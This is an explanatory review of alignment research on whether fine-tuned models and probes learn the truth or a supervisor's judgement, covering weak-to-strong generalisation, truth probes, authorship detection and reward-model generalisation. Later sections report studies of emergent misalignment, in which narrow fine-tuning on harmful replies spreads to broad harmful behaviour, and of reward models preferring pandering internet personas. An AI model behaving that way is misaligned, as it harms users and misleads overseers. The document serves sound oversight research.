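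A simplified version of Lu's algebra shows why. Suppose correctness shifts the activations by 1 in one direction, up for right answers and down for wrong ones, and the model's own judgement shifts them by 2 in another, up for answers it accepts and down for those it rejects. A probe built from cases where the two agree weights each direction by the size of its shift. A right answer that the model rejects then scores (1 × 1) − (2 × 2) = −3, and a wrong answer that it accepts scores −1 + 4 = 3. When the two concepts conflict, the probe tracks the more prominent one, even though both fitted the training labels equally well.

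Lu also fitted a direction to the difference between all right and all wrong answers, including the conflicting ones, without using the models' judgements. When fitted on maths and applied to films, or the reverse, the direction still followed the model's own judgement in all eight comparisons.

These results show that a probe trained on entirely correct labels can track a different concept that usually agrees with the truth. They don't show how often this happens with typical truth probes, because they come from questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and from judgements it made with confidence. A model's judgement of its own answers also differs from a supervisor's judgement.

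### Where truth and the supervisor agree

A developer who wants a truth probe is likely to train it on questions whose answers seem certain. If the developer is also the supervisor, or shares the supervisor's education, those questions are like the ally trials. Truth and the supervisor's judgment will probably agree on them, so the probe could be detecting either one.

The questions the supervisor gets wrong correspond to the rival trials, but no word like "rival" or "Bob" marks them. Fitting a probe on both kinds of question would require correct labels for the ones the supervisor gets wrong.

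Developers can partly address this by testing the probe on questions that other people get wrong. For example, a developer who knows that 91 isn't prime can find people who think it is, and check whether the probe's output on such questions matches the truth or those people's answers. If it matches the truth, the probe isn't tracking what those people would say. It could still track misconceptions that the developer shares with most educated people, because the developer can't include those in the test.

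Choosing an earlier layer may also help, because the middle layers tracked the truth more reliably in both the Alice-and-Bob models and the secret-bit game. However, those models had learned to answer wrongly when the prompt contained a cue and correctly when it didn't. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead always use a process that doesn't track the truth and fails only on questions people can't check, a case their experiments do not cover. They suggest fine-tuning a model on labels with errors that nothing in the prompt signals, then testing whether a probe can detect the answers in which the model repeats those errors.

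## Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a small model answers a set of questions, and researchers fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those answers. Burns and colleagues proposed this setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. The student can learn either to do the task or to predict what the small model would say. This is close to the test Mallen and colleagues suggested, because the small model's answers contain errors that nothing in the prompt indicates.

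### Measuring the gap

For each language task, they split the training data in half. They fine-tuned a small base model on the correct labels for one half and used its predictions on the other half as weak labels. They then fine-tuned a larger base model on the weak labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to measure how well it could do with good supervision. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

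The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap between the supervisor and this ceiling that the student closes:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%.

A student can have a PGR of zero either because it imitates all of its supervisor's answers or because it makes the same number of mistakes as the supervisor but on different questions. To tell these apart, one has to check which questions each model gets wrong.

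### The results in 2023

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every case, but by very different amounts.

| Task | What counts as correct | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets | Facts, the meaning of a passage, or people's judgements | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size |
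| Comparisons of chatbot replies | The reply a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

As the middle column shows, only some of these tasks compare truth with a supervisor's judgment. For the chatbot replies, the "correct" label is a person's opinion, and four of the 22 language datasets consist of moral judgments. On such tasks, a high PGR means that the student picked up typical human judgment more readily than a small model's errors, as the earlier argument about familiar types of people would lead us to expect. It doesn't mean that truth is more salient than human judgment. That argument doesn't explain why PGR was lowest on the chatbot replies, and Burns and colleagues list this difference as an open question.

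The low PGR in chess is not clear evidence of imitation either. In a separate experiment, models trained on correct solutions to easy puzzles did no better on hard puzzles than the same models without fine-tuning. A student could therefore fail on hard puzzles even if its supervisor made no mistakes. But students with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than without fine-tuning, so the weak labels must have suppressed some of what those students could already do.

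These results come from models that are now several generations old, but later work confirms the basic pattern. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still describes existing methods as far from recovering strong models' full capabilities. Its method estimates which questions the strong model can already answer, trains the model on its own answers to those, and uses weak labels only for the rest.

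*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that a strong model trained on a weak model's labels does nearly as well as one trained on correct labels if the unreliable labels are discarded. To identify these, a small network trained on a few correct labels predicts from the weak model's activations whether each of its answers is right. This suggests that wrong labels cause most of the shortfall. The method couldn't be used directly with human supervisors because it needs the supervisor's activations.

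### Signs of imitation

Plain fine-tuning often produced students whose agreement with their supervisors was noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which indicates copying. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that was always right would agree with it on exactly 70. A student that agrees on 80 and is right on 76 must share 17 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes and make 7 of its own.

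Some of those 17 could be hard questions that the student would have missed anyway. The change in accuracy during training is better evidence. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the chatbot replies often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had seen every training example once. Learning the supervisor's errors would make a student worse as training continues, which hard questions alone wouldn't do.

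Burns and colleagues estimated the damage by checking accuracy against correct labels throughout training and choosing the best stopping point. Stopping there raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the replies and 15 on the language questions. A developer without correct labels couldn't find this point, but the gain shows that the students were closer to the truth earlier in training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and further experiments, and warns against training the strong model for too long.

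This is roughly what the worked example with prior odds predicts, although the students were far from fully imitating the supervisor, at least on the language questions.

Larger students also agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit those errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when data are limited. They cite similar findings from knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions.

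On yes-or-no questions, however, disagreeing with a wrong supervisor means being right. Larger students would therefore agree less with the errors if they knew more, even if they found imitation easy. Chess separates the two explanations better because there are many wrong moves, so a student can disagree with a wrong supervisor and still be wrong. Agreement fell with student size there too, even though accuracy stayed roughly flat under the smallest supervisors. The larger students seem to have made different mistakes rather than fewer, which supports the idea that a small model's errors are hard to copy.

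Another experiment tested whether students could depart from the labels if training allowed it. It replaced each weak label with a mixture of the label and the student's current answer, a change known as the confidence loss. For the largest students, the student's answer eventually made up 75% of the mixture. At that weight, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the student leans towards "no", the target for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2.

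With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students' agreement with their supervisors fell mainly on questions the supervisors got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it was trained on. When these students disagreed with a small model, their answers were evidently right more often than not. But the method strengthens whatever answer the student already favours, so it would also strengthen a popular misconception.

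### Errors that are easy to imitate

The good results may depend on the small model's errors being hard to copy. Burns and colleagues tested this by varying the errors while keeping their number the same.

In the first test, the supervisor and student were both linear probes on a single model's activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the activations and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly.

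| Weak labels | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| The limited probe's answers | Little improvement on the supervisor, and many of its errors |
| Correct labels with the same number of random errors | Accuracy well above that of the labels |
| The limited probe's answers with random errors added | Accuracy close to the limited probe's |

The last row combines the other two. The student removed the random errors but kept the predictable ones, so it recovered the supervisor's judgment rather than the truth. It did this even though it had what it needed to be more accurate, and would have been if trained on correct labels.

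In another test, they fine-tuned whole models on labels with different kinds of error, including random errors and errors on the longest questions. PGR varied widely across the kinds of error. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on a weak model's labels often improved at first and then began to copy its errors. Errors on the longest questions follow a rule that is very easy to learn, and students began to copy them much sooner.

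The most extreme test put the supervisor's answer in the prompt. Each question ended with "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect", followed by "What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss, though the 5% figure is very uncertain.

As in the experiments with Alice's stated opinion, the student doesn't need to represent anyone's beliefs. It can match every label just by repeating a word. A real supervisor's judgment is much harder to predict. The result still shows that the students' preference for the right answer is limited, and that an easy enough alternative overrides it almost completely.

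### How salient the tasks were

The other half of the explanation is that the student already represents the task well. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples came close to fine-tuning, as the first section described. Burns and colleagues also tried prompts with examples labelled by the weak supervisor. These did worse than prompts with correct labels, but improved with better supervisors. For the largest students, the weakly labelled prompts matched or beat plain fine-tuning on the full set of weak labels.

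If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, only about 17% of five-example prompts will contain no mistakes (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A large model therefore usually has to infer the task from a prompt that includes wrong labels. It can probably do this because five examples are enough to indicate the kind of question but too few to reveal the supervisor's pattern of errors. Shrivastava and colleagues' success with random labels is consistent with this explanation.

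If salience matters, raising it should help. To test this on the chatbot replies, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without labels showing which replies people preferred. They gave the ceiling model the same extra training to keep the comparison fair. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the best point, it reached 30–40%, comparable to the other tasks.

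This is one of the few experiments designed to change salience and then test what the student learns from fine-tuning. But the extra training may have helped for other reasons. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text could have taught the student what good replies look like. The target is also what people preferred, so any increase was in the salience of a human judgment.

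The probe results from the first section suggest that a student can represent more of the truth than its answers show. Fine-tuning on weak labels raised the accuracy of a probe fitted to correct labels from 72% to 78%, which is 60% of the gain from fine-tuning on correct labels. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers.

This result resembles the one for models trained to answer as Bob, whose middle layers often tracked the truth when their answers did not. But a probe for the supervisor's answers might have improved as much as the probe for truth did. Without that comparison, the result shows that fine-tuning made the task more salient, but not that it favoured truth over the supervisor's answers.

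### Which errors a student copies

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a theory covering both halves of the explanation. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a linear function to representations fixed by pretraining. Each model's representation has some main directions, which a reasonably sized sample reveals reliably. The other directions can help the model memorise its training examples but have almost no effect on new ones.

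A weak model makes mistakes when the correct answers depend on something outside its main directions. A student copies those mistakes to the extent that its own main directions can express them. In symbols, the central result is

PredGap ≈ (1/n) ‖Pₛ(I − P_w)y‖²

Here y is the list of n correct labels, and I leaves a list unchanged. P_w keeps the part of a list that the weak model can express through its main directions, and Pₛ does the same for the strong model. So (I − P_w)y is the part of the correct labels that the weak model misses, and Pₛ keeps the part of this error that the strong model can express. PredGap is the average squared difference between the strong model's predictions after training on weak labels and its predictions after training on correct ones.

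Xue and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case. The correct answer y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and ζ is unrelated noise with the same mean and variance. The weak model's one main direction mixes the two, with 60% of its variance coming from y and 40% from ζ. When the weak model is trained on correct labels, its best prediction is about 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error is therefore about 0.4y − 0.49ζ, whose average square is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

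The strong model's only main direction is y. In training, it fits the weak model's predictions almost perfectly, including the noise. But ζ is not among its main directions, so it fits the noise using its minor directions, and that part of the fit does not carry over to new examples. On new examples it predicts 0.6y, so its error is 0.4y, with an average square of 0.16.

The formula also covers a student that does represent the source of the supervisor's noise.

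| Student's main directions | What it learns from the weak labels | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| y only | 0.6y | 0.16 |
| y and ζ | 0.6y + 0.49ζ | 0.40 |

The second student is no better than its supervisor, even though it represents the truth perfectly and would make no errors if trained on correct labels. So in this theory, a student with a salient truth feature outperforms its supervisor only if it also lacks a convenient feature for whatever makes the supervisor wrong.

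The more salient a direction is, the more the student learns from the labels along it, because fine-tuning usually includes some pressure to keep the weights small. If the activations have variance λ along a direction and β is the strength of this pressure, the student keeps a fraction λ/(λ + β) of what the labels contain along that direction. With β at 0.1, it keeps 91% along a direction with a variance of 1, but only 9% along one with a variance of 0.01. It would therefore copy far more of the labels' errors along the first direction than along the second.

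To check the theory, Xue and colleagues computed the size of Pₛ(I − P_w), which requires both models' representations but no labels. They kept the strong model fixed, varied the weak one, and compared this number with the student's error.

| Strong model | Weak models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MolBERT, a model of molecules | 150 small transformers | Predicting physical properties of molecules |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into vectors | 22 similar models | Moral judgements |
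| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension |

The two were strongly correlated in all three settings, including Qwen-7B, where fine-tuning changed the whole model rather than only a linear function on top. Among weak models of modest size, the number also predicted the student's error, while the weak model's size did not.

This supports the theory only indirectly. A better weak model covers more of the space and makes fewer mistakes, so it lowers both the number and the student's error, regardless of which mistakes the student copies. A more direct test would check whether students copy the errors that lie along their main directions and drop the others. Researchers also had to choose how many directions to count as main ones and assume a strength for the pressure on the weights. They couldn't compute the number for a human supervisor,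 because a human has no activations to compare.

A student can also beat its supervisor for reasons unrelated to a salient truth feature. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that this can happen because the supervisor overfits its own training data and the student does not. In another mechanism from the paper, the student learns easy features from the supervisor and gets harder ones from its broader pretraining. Only this second mechanism resembles the salience explanation, and a positive PGR does not show which mechanism produced it.

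The supervisor's accuracy also doesn't determine what the student learns. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses linear students trained on labels from one or more supervisors. In one example, supervisors with the same average error produce students with errors of 3 or 6, depending on whether the supervisors' largest mistakes lie in directions the student can represent.

Another of their examples shows why nobody can settle the matter without correct labels. A supervisor's answers contain a component that the student cannot represent and therefore drops. That component could be true or mistaken, and a researcher without correct labels would observe the same things in either case.

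| | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The dropped component is true | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| The dropped component is a mistake | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student gets worse in one case and better in the other, and Li and Cai show that a few correct labels can be enough to tell which case applies. Their results do not extend to fine-tuning a whole network. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) find that, under common statistical assumptions, some error remains whether one trains on the weak labels directly or refines them first.

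### Small models as stand-ins for people

On an optimistic reading, students beat their supervisors because pretraining makes the truth more salient than the supervisor's judgment. Burns and colleagues themselves raise the main objection. Pretraining taught the strong models to predict text that people wrote, so they may imitate a human supervisor's errors much more readily than they imitated those of the small models that supervised them in these experiments.

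Their own tests strengthen the objection, because students filtered out unpredictable errors and kept predictable ones. Xue and colleagues' formula gives the same result for a student that represents the source of the errors. If a model represents common misconceptions about as prominently as the truth, labels from someone who holds those misconceptions should teach it to repeat them.

How much this matters depends on the kind of human error. A student model should filter out most careless mistakes, and a labeller's private misconceptions may be as hard to copy as a small model's errors. The most worrying errors are misconceptions that the labeller shares with many writers.

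Burns and colleagues also point out that the pretraining text contains human answers to many of these tasks, so good performance may have been unusually easy to bring out. To address this, they used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to label photographs for two newer DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time.

| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR |
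|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| Larger DINO model | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

A student can therefore beat its supervisor without having seen human answers in pretraining. This doesn't answer the objection about imitation, because the DINO models didn't learn to predict AlexNet's mistakes in pretraining either.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) comes closer to varying how familiar the supervisor is. It measured how similar each weak model's answers were to the student's before training, and tested whether this similarity predicted the student's improvement. It paired four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three strong ones of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the original language tasks. According to Li and Cai, the paper found that students gain more when the two models' knowledge is complementary, beyond what the supervisor's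 accuracy explains.

That fits the idea that a student benefits least from a supervisor whose errors it can easily predict, but a simpler explanation is that a model can learn little from the labels of another model with the same knowledge and the same mistakes. The paper gives the example of a student with 60% accuracy that reaches 75% after training on labels from a supervisor with 70% accuracy. Such a student has probably learned something from the labels in addition to using its existing knowledge, so not all of a positive PGR comes from the salience of truth in the base model.

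The supervisors in that study are still models, as in Xue and colleagues' experiments. Base models have also changed since 2023. Newer ones were probably trained on far more text written by language models, so a small model's errors may be more familiar to them than to GPT-4. If so, repeating the original experiment with a current base model could give a lower PGR for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of the task.

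Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which children of about eight or nine label the data for a strong model. Researchers would need to compare the children with a small model that is right equally often, because Burns and colleagues' random-error tests show that models can learn very different things from equally accurate labels. They could then count how many of each supervisor's mistakes the strong model repeats on new questions. If it repeated more of the children's mistakes, even on questions where a probe can read the right answer from the base model, that would be good evidence that familiarity with people makes their judgment easier to learn.

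## What fine-tuning picks up when several concepts fit the labels

A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can copy the errors in them. But correct labels can also teach the wrong concept if it fits them as well as the intended one. Laubrock trained a base model to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and tested what it learned from different sets of labels.

### Five sets of training data

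The base model was OLMo 2 7B. All five training sets contained the same 20,000 ordinary conversations from OLMo 2's original fine-tuning data. Four also contained about 2,000 judgments of short German news texts. The human-written texts came from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, and the language models Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B wrote the AI texts on similar topics.

| Training set | Labels on the news texts |
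|---|---|
| No judgments | None |
| Correct | Who wrote the text |
| Stereotype | "AI" if the text is relatively formal, "human" otherwise |
| Random | "AI" or "human" at random |
| Topic | Whether the text is about politics, business or society |

A model trained on the random labels learns the question and the answer words, but no rule for choosing between the answers. Training on the topic labels gives a model practice at judging texts, with no mention of who wrote them.

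Laubrock tested the trained models on new texts from the same news collection and on three other kinds of text: local newspaper articles, summaries of textbook chapters, and students' chat messages, each with AI-written counterparts. The table shows the AUROC of the models' answers, with AI texts as the positive cases. These values are converted from Laubrock's d′ values using d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

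| Training labels | New news texts | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Stereotype | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Topic | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

Training on correctly labeled news texts greatly improved the model's answers on the local newspaper and the textbooks, even though other AI systems had written those texts. On the chat messages, the same training reversed the ranking, so the model tended to rate the students' messages as more likely to come from an AI.

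### Authorship or the features of AI news

At least two concepts fit the correct labels. One is that an AI wrote the text, and the other is that the text has the features that distinguish AI-written news from human news. Both concepts give the same labels on news but can give different labels on chat messages.

To find out which one the model had learned, Laubrock fitted a probe to the base model's activations on the news texts before this training. Without refitting, the probe also ranked the chat messages backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.38. If the model had learned to use the same news features, its answers should correlate with the probe's scores across messages.

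The rank correlation between the scores and the answers was 0.68 after training on correct labels, but between −0.12 and 0.04 after training on random labels, topic labels or none. With correct labels, it was also high among the human messages alone (0.70) and the AI messages alone (0.63), so the overall reversal doesn't explain the correlation.

Simple classifiers that counted words or short strings of letters in the same news texts also ranked the chat messages backwards, but their scores correlated less strongly with the model's answers, at 0.32 and 0.43. Training therefore seems to have connected the answers to something the base model already represented, beyond these surface patterns. The evidence is limited because Laubrock knew about the reversal before running this test, and because a probe fitted to the local newspaper instead gave a weaker correlation of 0.51.

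This supports the idea that fine-tuning picks up features from pretraining. It does not show that fine-tuning picked up a narrow authorship feature over a general one, because the model may not have had a general one. Probes trained on news could not classify chat messages, although probes trained on other chat messages could. But truth probes often work on new topics, so a truth feature might carry over better from one kind of question to another.

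### Labels that follow a stereotype

The stereotype labels are the closest thing in this study to a supervisor with a predictable misconception, although they came from a formula rather than from people's judgments. The formula scored each text's formality by its average word length, share of long words and share of capitalised nouns. The more formal half of the human texts and the more formal half of the AI texts were labelled "AI", so exactly half the labels were correct.

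If the model learned to use formality, its answers should improve where AI texts are more formal than human ones and get worse where they are less formal. The formality score alone has an AUROC for authorship of 0.70 on the textbook summaries, 0.39 on the local newspaper and 0.40 on the chat messages. The trained model's AUROCs were 0.59, 0.40 and 0.42, which is the expected pattern.

However, only the improvement on the textbook summaries was clearly distinguishable from the effect of random labels. On the local newspaper, the difference could be due to chance, and on the chat messages, random labels lowered the score almost as much. The more formal texts also tended to be shorter and were more often about business and domestic politics, so the model might have learned one of those features instead of formality.

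The effects were much smaller than those of correct labels. But the test measures authorship, so even a model that followed the formality score perfectly would reach only 0.70 on the textbook summaries. The smaller effects therefore don't mean that the stereotype was harder to learn.

These labels also don't test whether a model learns the truth or the stereotype, because training on labels that are right only half the time doesn't reward learning the truth. A better test would use a supervisor who labels 90% of the texts correctly and follows the stereotype on the rest.

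### What a model represents and what its answers use

Laubrock distinguishes between what a model represents about a text, measured with probes, and how it uses that information, measured by its answers. A model fine-tuned on correct news labels still represented the information needed to classify chat messages, but it used that information badly in its answers. A probe fitted to some chat messages classified others with an AUROC of about 0.82, compared with 0.84 in the base model. The fine-tuned model's own answers scored 0.34 on the same messages, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

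Fine-tuning mostly changed the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Probes fitted to the base model's activations worked almost as well on the fine-tuned models for the text itself, but much less well at the end of the prompt, especially after training on correct labels. Training on random labels also changed these activations considerably but had little effect on the answers, so a large change in activations is not good evidence that a model has learned a new concept.

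A model's answers can follow a different feature from the one a question asks about. Laubrock showed base models hotel reviews, some genuine and others by people who had never stayed at the hotel, and asked which were genuine. Probes distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but the models tended to choose the positive reviews. Whether a review was positive or negative accounted for 41–90% of the variation in their answers, so sentiment was more salient than genuineness by the prompting measure. Post-training largely removed this tendency in most of the models, but it didn't consistently make their answers more accurate.

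### Negated statements

The authorship results come from a single-author preprint and are hard to check because Laubrock cannot share the test texts. The newspaper articles are confidential, the textbook summaries are under copyright, and the students have not yet been asked to consent to publication. Other researchers can repeat the paper's experiments on negated statements, which use public data.

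On the authorship texts, the developers' post-training made answers less accurate in 14 of 18 comparisons. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", it improved the answers of several base models that had done poorly. The table shows how well the answers separate true statements from false ones, measured by AUROC.

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
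| OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Gemma base models rarely answered with "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable. In every base model, probes could already distinguish the true statements from the false ones (see the first section).

Results from probes trained only on statements without "not" suggest what went wrong. These probes failed on negated statements, as Levinstein and Herrmann's had, with an AUROC of 0.18 in the OLMo 2 base model and 0.16 in Apertus. They had picked up whether the city and the country belong together rather than whether the statement is true. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe scored 0.69 in OLMo 2 and 0.98 in Apertus. Fine-tuning had apparently made truth easier to pick up from statements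 without "not", but Laubrock did not test, statement by statement, whether the base models' answers had depended on the city and country belonging together.

The repair from fine-tuning can change how a model represents a statement, as well as how it uses that information to answer. Laubrock copied activations for the statement from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the base model, leaving everything else unchanged. Doing this at one middle layer produced 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, it produced at most 23%, and most of the repair was in the activations after the statement.

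The training data may explain why post-training helped with judging whether statements were true but not with judging whether an AI had written a text. The developers' fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 contained 2,685 requests for the first judgment, but a search found none for the second. The data for Apertus were similar. This is only a correlation, and other training examples, such as maths problems, might have taught the models to read negations carefully. If the explanation is right, post-training could make truth more salient when the model is prompted than it was in the base model.

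### A preference for internet personas

Some earlier evidence concerns reward models, which developers use to score answers when training other models. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained Llama models to choose which of two replies followed an instruction better. For each of 69 combinations, they trained on one kind of task and tested on another.

At first, the models seemed to have learned a general concept of following instructions. A 30-billion-parameter model that had learned to judge Python programs was right on about 84% of US history questions. Training on easy visual puzzles, presented as text, led to about 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

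Clymer and colleagues then designed tests in which the correct reply differed from what a typical person on the internet might write. In one, the instruction forbids replying in capital letters but mentions that doing so would earn $100, so the correct reply turns down the money. The table compares some of the results with the accuracy the same model could reach after training on the test task itself.

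| Training task | Test | Accuracy | After training on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
| Programming | TruthfulQA | 59% | 94% |
| Programming | Requests for wrong answers to science questions | 42% | 95% |
| Visual puzzles | Questions that tempt people into reasoning errors | 13% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50%, so in the bottom row the model strongly preferred the typical human error. Clymer and colleagues conclude that reward models favour personas that resemble internet text. One exception was a model trained on visual puzzles, which on one test chose the reply that didn't pander to the user 94% of the time.

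The models' mistakes also resembled those made by always choosing the reply with the higher probability under the base model. The trained 30-billion-parameter model matched this rule on 70% of the test examples but chose the correct reply on only 66%. The model could do most of the tasks after training on them, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain this result.

The models may also have learned the rule because it worked well on the training data. If so, they should have made more of the rule's mistakes when it had been more accurate in training, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that features common in pretraining text are more salient, but they say their evidence for this is also weak.

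A few counterexamples were often enough to change what the model learned. In most of the cases examined, replacing 6 of 650 training examples with examples from the test task completely changed the results. A developer whose model has learned the supervisor's judgment might therefore need only a few counterexamples to correct it. However, one model that had learned to prefer shorter replies kept this preference even when 10% of the examples contradicted it.

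Probes did somewhat better than fine-tuning on the 15 hardest combinations. A difference-in-means probe improved on the simple rule by 12% and fine-tuning by 4%, out of a possible 48%. The probe was still close to chance or worse on six of the 15.

These experiments used Llama models from 2023, so the results may not hold for current models. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgments. The tests can therefore show whether a model gives good answers or those of a careless internet persona, but not whether it follows the truth or the judgment of a well-informed supervisor.

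### Two solutions to the same training data

Comparing a fine-tuned model with a copy trained to learn the rival concept helps explain why the model learned the concept it did. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful replies in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others.

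Suppose every training example gives dangerous medical advice. A model could fit these examples by giving dangerous advice only about medicine (the narrow solution) or by giving harmful answers about everything (the general solution). Models tend to learn the general solution, which experts failed to predict in a survey.

Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can also learn the narrow solution, if training includes a loss based on KL divergence. KL divergence measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, so such a loss can penalise a model for changing its answers where they should stay the same. They found a linear representation of each solution and compared the two in three ways:

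- **Loss:** The general solution fitted the training data better.
- **Robustness:** The general solution held up better when they perturbed it.
- **Influence on pretraining text:** The general solution had a greater effect on the model's predictions for text like that used in pretraining.

All three comparisons favour the solution that models usually learn. They also measure something other than the outcome, so the reasoning isn't circular. But Soligo and colleagues compared general with narrow misalignment, not truth with a supervisor's judgment. They also already knew which solution models usually learn, so the measurements haven't yet been used to predict an unknown outcome.

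Other research on emergent misalignment gives some evidence that pretraining influences what fine-tuning picks up. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule but found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could also use a model's activations on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards.

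*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining data, using artificial tasks that each had an aligned and a misaligned version. For a hard task, more misaligned examples in pretraining made the misaligned behaviour spread further after narrow fine-tuning. The ratio of the effect on other cases to the effect on the case used in training rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. For an easy task, the pretraining data made little difference. If a supervisor's judgment is similarly hard to learn, how often it appears in pretraining text could matter a great deal.

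*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is sensitive to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad replies differed in length. Once the researchers removed that difference, they could misalign and realign models repeatedly. A comparison between truth and a supervisor's judgment would need similar controls, such as ensuring that the supervisor's mistakes don't occur mainly on long questions.

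### The same measurements for truth and a supervisor

Researchers could adapt these measurements by training two copies of a base model. Both would train on the same set of questions that the supervisor answers correctly. One copy would also train on the correct answers to some questions the supervisor gets wrong, and the other on the supervisor's answers to those questions. The first copy should then follow the truth, and the second the supervisor. Without the added questions, both copies would have the same training data, as the two probes did in the secret-bit game.

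| Measurement | What researchers would compare | Evidence that truth is more salient |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | How well each model fits the shared questions after an equally large change to its weights | The truth model has the lower loss |
| Robustness | How much each model's loss on those questions rises after equally large random changes to its weights | The truth model's loss rises less |
| Influence on pretraining text | How much the base model's predictions change when researchers shift its activations along each direction | The truth direction changes them more |

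The loss comparison should leave out the questions the supervisor gets wrong. Otherwise, as in the first section's worked example, the supervisor's mistakes alone would give the supervisor model a lower loss, even if truth were far easier to learn.

To compare influence, suppose the base model gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each. A shift along the truth direction changes these probabilities to 60% and 40%, while an equally large shift along the supervisor direction changes them to 52% and 48%. The KL divergence from the original probabilities is about 0.020 for truth and 0.0008 for the supervisor, so the truth direction has roughly 25 times the influence on this prediction. Researchers would need to average over many texts and compare both directions with random ones, because any large enough shift disrupts a model's predictions. The choice of texts also matters, because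 a direction for common misconceptions might have more influence on forum posts than on encyclopedia articles.

Researchers could then fine-tune a third copy of the base model on only the questions the supervisor answers correctly, much like in the earlier prompting test. They could repeat this with different supervisors to find out whether any of the three measurements predicts which concept the third copy picks up.
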